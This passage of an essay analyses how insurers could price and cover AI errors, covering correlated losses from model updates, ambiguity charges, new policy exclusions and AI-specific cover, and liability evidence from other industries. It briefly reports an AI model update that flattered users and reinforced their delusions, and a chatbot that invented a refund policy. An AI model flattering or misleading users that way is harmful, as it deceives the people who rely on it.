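Car insurance comes close to meeting all of these. None of them requires the insurer to predict an individual loss.

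### The parts of a premium

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies whose AI systems all use the same model. Each company handles 100,000 cases a year, and its system makes a costly error in one case in 100,000, so the company expects one such error a year. Each error costs $50,000, which the insurer pays in full.

The largest part of the premium is the expected loss, $50,000 per company or $50 million in total. Expenses such as sales and claims handling might add $10,000 per company.

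The insurer also has to charge for variability, because some years are worse than average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly total (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is about $1.6 million. To pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, the insurer needs about $4 million of capital on top of the expected losses. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, each premium rises by about $330. With a hundred times as many insured companies, the increase would be only about $33.

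The last part is a charge for ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probability itself. If the insurer has good evidence that the error rate is one in 100,000, this charge can be close to zero, and the premium is about $60,300.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a formula designed for AI:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

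Severity is the cost of an incident, and exposure is how much the client uses the system. In the example, an incident costs $50,000 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in each case, so the expected loss over 100,000 cases is $50,000. The other factors adjust this for the system's design, the client's sector and the chance that many clients suffer losses together. The formula has no separate factor for ambiguity. The paper's lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in showing that insurers can price them.

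### Errors that arrive together

Now suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the model's developer releases an update that multiplies every client's error rate by ten for the whole year. The insurer would then pay about $500 million instead of $50 million. Its expected loss rises to

0.98 × $50 million + 0.02 × $500 million = $59 million,

which is only 18% more than before. But the standard deviation rises from about $1.6 million to about $63 million.

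Even that figure understates the danger. The insurer needs about $444 million of capital to meet its one-in-200 standard. If losses followed the usual bell curve, about $160 million would be enough, but an insurer holding that amount would go bankrupt after a bad update, which would cost it $441 million more than it expected to pay.

Nobody can measure the 2% chance precisely, either. If, to be safe, the insurer prices the policy as though the chance were 4%, it adds another $9,000 per company for ambiguity.

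| Part of the premium | Independent errors | With a possible bad update |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $59,000 |
| Expenses | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Variability | $330 | $35,500 |
| Ambiguity | $0 | $9,000 |
| Total | $60,330 | $113,500 |

In 49 years out of 50, the companies make as many errors as before, yet their insurance costs nearly twice as much. A model that erred twice as often, but independently and at a stable rate, would cost about $110,500 to insure, slightly less than the model these companies use.

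Signing up more companies doesn't solve the problem. In Cummins's model, the capital needed per policy is

*z* × √(*σ*²/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*c*),

where *z* depends on how safe the insurer wants to be, *σ* is the standard deviation of one policyholder's losses, *N* is the number of policyholders and *c* is the average covariance, a measure of how far their losses rise and fall together. If losses are independent, *c* is zero and the capital per policy shrinks towards nothing as *N* grows. Otherwise it never falls below *z*√*c*. The formula assumes a bell curve, so it gives the wrong amount for the bad update, but the capital needed per company still doesn't shrink.

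Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the risk that one cause will produce losses under many policies at once. They often buy cover for it from reinsurers, which can combine risks from different parts of the world. Cummins gives the example of tornadoes in the American Midwest and in Australia, which are independent. A model update can reach both places on the same day, so AI losses there may not be independent.

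Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A fault in one model can therefore affect many policyholders at once. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Errors can also share a cause when one of the three large cloud companies has a failure, when an attack works on every model, or when agents set off one another's mistakes. A single court ruling can also raise the cost of claims against many policyholders at once.

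Many application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, which Trout and colleagues expect to limit the damage. A backup should work well when a model goes offline, but it helps less when the model gives plausible wrong answers, because somebody has to notice the errors before switching, and different models often make the same mistakes. Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable if policies exclude some shared losses, but they expect this to change quickly.

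### What the insurer gains from predictable errors

An insurer benefits directly from being able to predict how many errors will occur overall, because a stable error rate with independent errors removes most of the charges for variability and ambiguity from the premium. Predicting which cases will go wrong helps the insurer only if someone uses the predictions to prevent losses. The insurer must also be able to see that this prevention is happening before it can lower the premium to reflect it.

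The insurer of a strictly liable deployer would expect to pay $2.5 million a year with System B. With System A, it would expect to pay $500,000 a year if the deployer reviews every flagged case and $5 million if the deployer reviews none, so System A is cheaper to insure only if the deployer reviews more than about 56% of the flagged cases. An insurer that can't check how many the deployer reviews, and expects the share to be lower than that, will charge more for System A.

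An insurer may be able to check whether people review a system's work. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask how often people override a system, and they note that an agent's logs can show whether human checks took place. With such records, an insurer could charge System A's deployer up to $2 million a year less than System B's. The deployer pays $100,000 for the reviews, so the discount would give it a strong reason to choose System A and keep reviewing.

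System A also has its own accumulation risk. If an update broke its flags without changing its error rate, the number of errors that get through would rise from 10 to 100 for every deployer at once. An insurer that monitored only the error rate would miss this.

### How underwriters price ambiguity

The $9,000 ambiguity charge in the example was invented, but researchers have asked insurance professionals what they would charge. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports three surveys. One was mailed to 1,165 American actuaries, who calculate insurance premiums, and received 463 valid replies.

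In one scenario, a computer manufacturer wanted to insure 100,000 components, each of which would cost $100 to repair. Some actuaries read that all experts agreed on the probability of a breakdown. Others read that experts disagreed widely and were very unsure. The breakdowns were either independent or perfectly correlated, meaning that every component would fail or none would. When the best estimate was 1%, the expected cost was $1 per component, and the median answers imply these premiums:

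| | Agreed probability | Ambiguous probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent breakdowns | $1.05 | $2.00 |
| Perfectly correlated breakdowns | $1.22 | $11.11 |

Correlation alone raised the premium by about a sixth, and ambiguity alone nearly doubled it. Together they raised it more than tenfold. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so the figures are rough. But a possible fault in a model that thousands of companies use would combine correlation and ambiguity in much the same way.

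Ambiguity mattered more for rarer losses. When breakdowns were independent and their probability was ambiguous, actuaries charged 1.25 times the expected cost if the best estimate was one in ten, and five times if it was one in a thousand. A developer whose system almost never errs might therefore pay a large premium relative to its expected losses, unless it can convincingly show how low its error rate is.

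Insurers have a financial reason to charge for ambiguity. Suppose the insurer with 1,000 clients thinks their shared error rate is equally likely to be half its best estimate or one and a half times it. It still expects to pay $50 million, but the standard deviation is now about $25 million, because an estimate that is too low is too low for every client. Uncertainty about a shared rate therefore has much the same effect as a shared accident.

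Underwriters also wanted higher premiums when a risk was uncertain. Another of the surveys drew 171 responses from 43 insurance companies. For an underground storage tank with a 1% chance of leaking and causing $1 million of damage, the expected loss was $10,000. The average answers implied a premium of $17,500 when the probability and the size of the loss were both well established, $27,000 when the probability was ambiguous, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too. These premiums were supposed to exclude expenses and profit.

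Some of the charge for uncertainty may be counted twice. One actuary started with an expected loss of $1,000, multiplied it by 100/70 and rounded the result up to $1,450. An underwriter who doesn't know that the actuary has already adjusted for uncertainty may add another charge for it.

Reinsurers also charged more for ambiguity, though only 123 of the 1,390 people surveyed replied. In follow-up interviews, they said they would probably offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed or a risk was unfamiliar. But they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact or couldn't tell how good the information was. A developer that keeps its test results secret may therefore be unable to buy cover, while one that shares results that experts dispute may only have to pay more.

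A later experiment found a smaller effect. For *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked 80 American insurance professionals in 2008 to price cover for 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane. Two risk-modelling firms either agreed that the chance of $100,000 in damage was 1%, agreed that it was between 0.5% and 2%, or disagreed, one saying 0.5% and the other 2%. Average one-year premiums were 25% higher when the firms gave a range, and 30% higher when they disagreed, than when they agreed on 1%.

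Part of that increase may arise because the midpoint between 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which is 25% above 1%. The researchers checked for this and still found a significant effect. But their check used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the $1,250 implied by the midpoint, so it probably overstated the remaining effect.

All these premiums come from questionnaires. *Ambiguity and risk taking in organizations*, a response to the 1993 paper, stresses that managers' decisions about risk also depend on the organisation around them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that insurers entering a new market may underprice policies to win customers and collect claims data before their rivals do. The first AI policies could therefore be too cheap, even though underwriters dislike ambiguity.

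### Why old claims are a poor guide

Insurers usually estimate the probability of a loss from past claims. The 1,000 companies in the example would produce about 1,000 claims a year, enough to measure a stable error rate to within about 6%. If the developer replaced the model every four months, each version would still produce about 333 claims, enough to measure its error rate to within about 11%.

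The bigger problem is delay. Lawsuits can take years to resolve, and many end in private settlements. If a claim takes two years to settle and the model changes every four months, the developer will have replaced the version at issue six times by then. Trout and colleagues also point out that agents often produce plausible wrong answers that nobody reports.

The risk also changes over time. They estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. They also calculate that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The data are noisy and mix very different kinds of harm, but if they are roughly right, an insurer that set its 2025 prices from 2023 claims would have charged about five times too much per unit of use for the same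 kind of incident.

Severity, however, seems to be rising. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, whereas recent lawsuits concern several deaths and lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If one claim can exceed all the others combined, the average of past claims is a poor predictor of the next year's losses.

Rapid change has one benefit for insurers. An undiscovered flaw in an AI model may disappear when the developer replaces the model, whereas asbestos claims kept arriving for decades after the exposure.

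### What tests can replace

Trout and colleagues want insurers to supplement claims data with tests of the current system. Benchmarks let an underwriter compare models, but give little information about how one will perform in a particular company. Performance evaluations use realistic tasks to estimate how often the client's own system fails. In red teaming, experts try to make the system fail, which gives an idea of how bad a loss could be. For groups of agents, testers can corrupt one agent's output and see whether the error spreads.

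Very low error rates are expensive to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs no more than once in 100,000 cases, a tester needs about 300,000 cases without an error. If an expert checks each answer for $3, the test costs $900,000, and the result applies only to the version tested. For the dose-checker, which errs once in ten million orders, confirming that rate the same way would cost $90 million.

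Catching a bad update is much cheaper. Suppose the developer tests every update on 100,000 cases and holds back any that makes four or more errors. A normal version would make one error on average, and the test would wrongly stop it about 2% of the time. A version with ten times the error rate would make ten on average, and the test would catch it about 99% of the time. Each test would cost $300,000. If testing reduced the chance of a bad update from 2% to 0.02%, the premium could fall from $113,500 to nearly $60,000, saving the 1,000 companies about $53 million a year.

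Testing works only if the test cases resemble real ones and the testers know what counts as an error. Such a test might well have missed the change to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had made the model more agreeable on purpose. Tests also can't show how a future court will rule. The insurer's clients don't control the updates, so the insurer would have to either persuade the model's developer to run the tests or charge less to clients whose supplier runs them.

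The $300,000 test buys aggregate predictability. It keeps the error rate stable, but it doesn't tell any client which of its cases to check.

### Pricing new risks with little data

Insurers have priced unfamiliar risks before they had many claims to study. Trout gives nuclear power as an example. A 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that they implied about one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest official report had estimated one every 20,000 years. In 1992, a researcher compared both figures with the accident record and found that the insurers' was closer.

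The surveys suggest another reading of this success. Insurers charge extra for variability and ambiguity, so a premium that implies an accident every 400 years doesn't show that they expected accidents that often. They may have expected far fewer and added a large margin for a catastrophe they couldn't measure. The premium would still have been prudent, but it would be weaker evidence that insurers can forecast new risks. The law also capped their exposure and the government agreed to cover losses above the cap, protections that AI insurers lack.

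Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, since one attack can hit many policyholders. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers then raised their prices. Trout attributes the rise in claims largely to the pandemic. Cyber policies limit or exclude many catastrophes, so the low 2017 figure partly reflects what insurers refused to cover.

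Insurers have sometimes failed to price a risk. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* reports that at least a dozen insurers offered cover for gradual pollution in 1983, but only one still did by the summer of 1986. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout concludes that insurers price a risk fairly well if they know it exists, even if they can't measure it accurately, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. Insurers now know about the risk of a faulty model update, so they can price it or limit how much they will pay.

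Pricing a whole market correctly is easier than pricing each client correctly. Trout accepts that cyber insurers' profits are little evidence of whether they can tell a careful company from a careless one, and reports that the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect the same difficulty with AI. An insurer may therefore rely on easily checked facts, such as the client's size and sector. Trout argues that even rough prices can discourage companies from using risky systems too widely, and that insurers can refuse to cover clients who lack particular safeguards. But an insurer that looked only at size and sector would charge the same premium for System A as for System B.

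## What insurers now exclude and what they cover

Many companies that use AI are insured against its mistakes more or less by accident. Their policies cover injuries, professional errors or data breaches without mentioning AI, so the insurer handles a claim involving AI like any other. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). Insurers are now starting to write AI into their policies, mostly to exclude it.

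### Silent AI

In the dose case, the hospital would turn to its malpractice policy, which covers careless treatment whether or not software played a part. A developer sued by a customer over faulty software would turn to its technology errors and omissions policy, which the law firm Fenwick says could cover liability from software errors. Fenwick also says cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI systems.

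Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, so insurers had set no price for it. Insurers also have trouble identifying AI losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet it doesn't reach the top 20 in claims data. Allianz thinks many AI losses are recorded under other labels, such as cyber or product liability. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that another insurer, AXA XL, published four ways AI could cause a loss, including a defective output that harms a third party, but didn't say which policy would pay for each.

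Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND spent much of 2026 reading insurers' filings with state regulators. Hinton (2026) summarises their findings in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Some insurers exclude AI and some expressly cover it, but the largest group does neither. A client of an insurer that does neither may well be covered, but is more likely to end up in a dispute about it.

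Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried because they think "silent" policies, which don't mention AI, already cover AI liability. They may be right about who pays, but silent cover adds no incentive to prevent AI errors, because the underwriter never asks about AI.

### The three standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three endorsements, which are add-ons that change a policy. They are optional, so each insurer decides whether to use them. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, describes what each one removes:

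- CG 40 47 applies to general liability policies. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, if the harm arises out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury, so the policy still pays if an AI error physically hurts someone.
- CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products a company has sold and work it has finished. It removes bodily injury and property damage.

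All three define generative AI as a machine-based system or model that learns from data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. A chatbot clearly fits. The dose-checker may not, because it only holds or passes orders, and Big "I" distinguishes generative AI from ordinary AI that processes data and makes decisions. But an insurer could argue that "hold" is a response. A hand-written dosing rule would fall outside the definition because it doesn't learn from data. A developer might therefore lose its cover by using a trained model instead of simple rules, even if the model made few errors and flagged them well.

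The words "arising out of" may matter even more. American courts often read them in insurance policies as requiring only some causal connection, a much looser test than proximate cause. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot how much weight a beam can bear, doesn't check the answer, and the beam falls on someone. The engineer was careless, but the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. In the dose case, the software's part in the death might be enough for the exclusion to apply.

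Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach, but considers the insurers' concern genuine. A badly calibrated vision system on a production line could pass an entire defective run before anyone noticed, and the insurer would face thousands of identical claims instead of one. (It isn't obvious that such a system is "generative" either.)

An insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies. According to Allianz, employees often use AI tools without approval or any record, which makes it hard to trace AI's role in a loss. A company with no records might therefore keep cover that a company with complete logs would lose. This is a bad incentive, because without logs nobody can look for patterns in a system's errors.

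If CG 35 08 excludes generative AI from the products liability policy of the dose-checker's developer, the developer might have no insurance for the patient's death. A technology errors and omissions policy probably wouldn't pay either, because these policies typically cover financial losses and exclude bodily injury.

### Broader exclusions and how far they have spread

Some insurers have gone much further than ISO. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkley has introduced such exclusions in policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper from the Washington think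 tank CSIS, points out that the word "alleged" could let an insurer refuse to pay because the claimant said AI was involved, even if it wasn't. According to Hinton's summary of the RAND study, the exclusion also applies to what a company says about its AI, so the policy wouldn't pay if investors sued executives for exaggerating what the company's AI could do.

Other insurers still cover AI losses but set a low sublimit, a cap on what the policy pays for one kind of loss. For example, a $10 million policy might pay only $250,000 for a loss caused by AI.

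Allen reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. Some insurers may never apply the exclusions they filed. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

Nobody has published a good figure for how many policies now contain an exclusion. PYMNTS cites an estimate that ISO forms underpin about 82% of American property and casualty policies, but that figure covers ISO's forms in general. Romanosky and Robinson found no data on how many insurers had adopted these three. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, which sells the cover that the exclusions remove, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. An insurance lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions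 Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) sees more and more filings and believes insurers will adopt the exclusions soon. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

A widely used chart makes the gap in cover look worse than it is. The chart, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, appeared in Jia, Eling and Wang's *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of insurance, and Allen counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But many of them would lack cover for any technology, since employment policies, for example, aren't meant to cover patent infringement. The chart does show cover for bodily injury and property damage from AI defects under product and general liability insurance, but CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 now let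 insurers remove that cover.

### Policies that cover AI errors

A smaller group of insurers sells policies written for AI. These policies differ most in their trigger, the event that makes the insurer pay.

Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the client agree on a target for a particular AI system, such as an accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the system performs worse than that. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and then insured it this way.

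Testudo began selling insurance in January 2026 to companies that use other firms' generative AI. Big "I" says the policy covers financial loss, injury and property damage that third parties suffer because of AI outputs, as well as defamation and copyright claims. A legal claim against the client during the policy period triggers coverage, so one harmful error can be enough. But because this is liability insurance, it pays no damages if a court finds that an insured hospital took reasonable care.

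Armilla sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, with limits of up to $25 million. According to Allen, they cover underperformance, hallucinations, inaccuracies and regulatory violations. A hallucination could be a single wrong answer, but "underperformance" implies a benchmark, so a buyer worried about rare errors would need to check whether one wrong answer is enough for a claim or whether the system's performance must first fall below an agreed level.

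The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures clients for up to $50 million and ties its insurance to AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. Meeting the standard helps a company get insured, but the policy still determines which errors the insurer pays for. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues argue that audits against a standard give underwriters test results quickly and give courts a benchmark for reasonable care. A standard could also require agents to pass doubtful cases to a person. An auditor would then have to check that the agents' errors fall among those cases, because a reviewer who is shown the wrong cases will catch very few errors.

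Several established insurers have added AI to existing policies, often for narrower risks:

- CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026.
- Coalition covers security failures involving AI and payments induced by deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video), which is narrower than cover for wrong answers.
- AXA XL covers corrupted training data, disputes over rights to the data, and violations of the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. A company that simply uses ChatGPT can't get this cover.

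Allen thinks AXA XL's limit is typical, because an underwriter can check the data and testing behind a client's own model but not behind one the client rents.

### What a performance threshold leaves out

System B makes 50 errors a year, each costing $50,000. Suppose the deployer has to pay for all of them, and can buy either a policy that covers every error or one that covers only errors beyond the seventieth in a year. (The threshold is invented, but it has to be somewhat above 50 to allow for ordinary bad luck.)

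| Errors in the year | Cover for every error pays | Cover above 70 errors pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2,500,000 | $0 |
| 65 | $3,250,000 | $0 |
| 100 | $5,000,000 | $1,500,000 |

If the system performs as promised and its errors are independent, it makes more than 70 errors in only about one year in 300. The threshold policy then pays less than $500 a year on average, while the deployer's errors cost $2.5 million. Almost all of the policy's value comes from protecting the deployer if the promised error rate is wrong or gets worse. It covers the risk that the total number of errors becomes unpredictable, but not the random errors that everyone expected.

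A policy that covers only errors beyond the first 70 can be sensible. If the deployer insured the 50 errors it expects, it would mostly be paying the insurer $2.5 million and getting the money back, less expenses. The threshold policy also preserves the deployer's incentive to reduce errors. Because it pays for the first 70 itself, it can still save $1.9 million a year by switching to System A and reviewing the flagged cases. With full cover at a flat premium, the switch would cost the deployer $100,000 in reviews and save it nothing.

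Whether the insurer has a reason to care about the flags depends on what the policy measures. System A's raw error rate is twice System B's, but if the policy counts only errors that get past review, System A has 10 and System B has 50. Counting only those errors would also protect System A's deployer if an update broke the flags.

A threshold works badly for errors as rare as the dose-checker's. The dose-checker's promised rate is one in ten million, or one death every ten years at a single hospital. If the insurer measures performance on that hospital's orders for one year, a single death is ten times the promised rate, and the policy pays for the first error. If the insurer measures performance across a thousand hospitals, the same death is one of about 100 expected that year, and the policy pays nothing. Threshold cover therefore suits systems that err often enough for insurers to measure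 the rate, such as the mortgage tool.

### What underwriters ask

Underwriters have started to ask about AI, but how thoroughly they ask varies widely. Beazley's underwriters ask a structured set of questions about how the client governs its use of AI. In *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025), Armilla describes technical evaluation of models as one of its core capabilities. It also requires continuing assessments of a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Testudo promises clients no "invasive, time-consuming audits".

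The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market in 2025 and found that underwriters collected little data on how clients use AI. In another survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a third survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues find this disconnect worrying, but the two surveys asked different questions, and a company can manage a chatbot well without having any plan for agents.

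Under one proposal, underwriters would add repeated tests to the annual questionnaire and ask about safeguards and staff training. Insurers would also get usage data from model suppliers, which would show whether a client's controls were still running.

There is little public evidence that any premium now depends on consistency or calibration. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes a study by the broker Willis's research network and Rutgers Business School that scored eight AI assistants on accuracy, consistency and robustness. The study didn't connect the scores to prices. Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that could include such scores in its factor for the system's design. They consider this urgent because agents' capabilities are improving faster than their consistency, robustness and predictability.

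Threshold policies come closest to pricing reliability, since a client with a stable, well-tested error rate should pay less. But an insurer that wanted to reward a client for knowing which cases will go wrong would also have to measure how well the client can tell those cases from the rest, and check that somebody reviews the doubtful ones.

### Where the recorded losses come from

Romanosky and Robinson also examined 713 publicly reported generative AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Misinformation or deepfakes accounted for 599 (84%) of the incidents. Intellectual property or improper training, both disputes over how developers built their models, accounted for 150 (60%) of the lawsuits. That leaves at most 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for everything else, including ordinary wrong answers that hurt somebody. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*,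 notes that companies merely deploying AI barely appear in the data.

This doesn't show that ordinary errors are rare, because people easily recognise a fake video of a politician as an AI incident, while a dose-checker's error may go unnoticed. Romanosky and Robinson caution that incident databases remain incomplete.

Another comparison suggests that AI failures seldom lead to lawsuits that insurers could learn from. *Visible to the Court* (2026) found that safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of recorded incidents but had no clear counterpart among the subjects of federal court opinions. The share can be higher than in the RAND data because this study wasn't limited to generative AI. Federal opinions leave out the many injury claims that settle or go to state courts. Insurers would still have little data for estimating the usual cost of a wrong answer.

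The consulting firm J.S. Held sees litigation moving from how developers build AI to how systems behave in use, according to *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* (Carolino, 2026). Snape reports in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (2026) that insurers that cover lawyers are beginning to see AI-related claims.

### Whether exclusions slow adoption

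Allen argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in America without intending to. Many businesses won't do what they can't insure, so an exclusion can work almost like a ban. For earlier risks, such as cyber risk, insurers eventually offered cover to clients who took precautions. Most are withdrawing cover for AI without offering such terms.

Allen doesn't blame insurers for excluding AI, since a single faulty model could cause losses for thousands of clients at once. Insurers also can't see how clients use AI, so they can't tell careful clients from careless ones. Jia and colleagues compared generative AI with nine standard conditions for insurability and found that it clearly failed three.

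Allen adds that AI losses have no typical size. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's invented refund policy, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Allen wrongly attributes this whole range to one failure, a system confidently producing false content. Anthropic's settlement was about pirated books used in training, and the engineering firm Arup, another of Allen's examples, lost $25 million to criminals using a deepfake. An insurer that covered only wrong answers from one kind of tool would face a much narrower range of losses.

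Some insurers object to the unpredictability itself. Mosaic told the Financial Times that language models' outputs were too unpredictable to insure, according to *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* (Tom's Hardware). But randomness is one of the nine conditions for insurability, so this objection is persuasive only if the overall error rate is also unknown or unstable.

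The evidence that exclusions slow adoption is indirect. Jia and colleagues' report draws on a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. Insurance may or may not relieve that fear. Business spending on advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, when nearly all policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI. Better evidence will come as companies renew their policies and find the new exclusions in them.

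Abraham and Sharkey expect the problem to solve itself, as it did for cyber insurance. That market began with small, limited policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Allen replies that this growth took about 20 years, and that AI users can't wait that long.

Exclusions can also improve deployers' incentives, because a strictly liable deployer without AI insurance pays for its own errors unless it goes bankrupt. It can't recover much from the developer if the contract resembles OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap OpenAI's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A deployer that paid $300,000 in fees over that period and lost $2.5 million to System B's errors would recover at most $300,000. The developer would therefore have little financial reason to look for patterns in its customers' errors.

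## Whether liability and insurance have made other products safer

AI lawsuits and AI insurance are too new to show whether the prospect of paying leads companies to find and fix their systems' weak points, but other industries have a longer record. Economists have compared what happened before and after legal changes that abruptly raised or lowered liability for some products and professions. Insurers have also spent more than 150 years studying failures that once looked like pure chance.

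### Medical devices

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) matched large product liability suits against 45 leading medical device firms with the firms' applications to the FDA to sell new devices between 1995 and 2020. During a suit, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category as the product in the suit. Its applications in other categories showed no such decline, and applications in that category recovered soon after the suit ended.

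Devices that firms introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones, in that reported problems with them were less likely to involve death or injury. This is some of the best evidence that lawsuits make products safer. But the law may also delay improvements. Lawyers advise caution about redesigning a device during a lawsuit, because the other side may present the change as evidence that the original was defective. The developer of the dose-checker could face the same problem if it found a fix while the family's claim was pending.

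Liability can also fall on companies that had little to do with the failure. Around 1990, jaw implants made by Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the loss of materials caused the decline, rather than a fall in demand. In 1998 Congress exempted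 suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of new devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not estimate how many injuries patients avoided because fewer new implants reached the market, so their study measures lost innovation but not safety.

They expect the same could happen in AI when a large supplier serves many industries, the harm is hard to predict, and the small companies that use its product are likely to go bankrupt. A company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of software firms fits this description. If a patient's death bankrupted one of those firms and the family sued the model's supplier, the supplier might stop selling to all hospitals. If it knew which medical uses were dangerous, it could withdraw from only those.

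Other studies found that liability encourages innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study in which firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research, though this was only a correlation. They had earlier found that states that reduced doctors' liability later produced fewer medical device patents. Doctors who worry about lawsuits may be more likely to buy safer devices.

### Small aircraft

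In 1994 Congress barred product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. About two-thirds of the fleet was already that old. The makers had built these planes decades earlier and could do little to change them, so any effect on accidents had to come from owners and pilots.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) found that accidents became less common after Congress ended the right to sue manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. A plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. The fall was about the same for planes that turned 18 in later years, and the effect disappeared when the researchers tested 1987 as a false date for the law. A stricter comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

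Pilots seem to have become more cautious. Night flying, which is much more dangerous, fell by 67%, though from a low level, and owners retired old planes sooner. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution blog post by Tabarrok, reports that the final published estimate was a 13.6% fall in accidents, much of it because people flew less and changed how they flew.

This study can't show whether the makers became less careful about new planes, because it holds their efforts fixed. But there is evidence that high liability costs had made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that these costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90%. The ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000.

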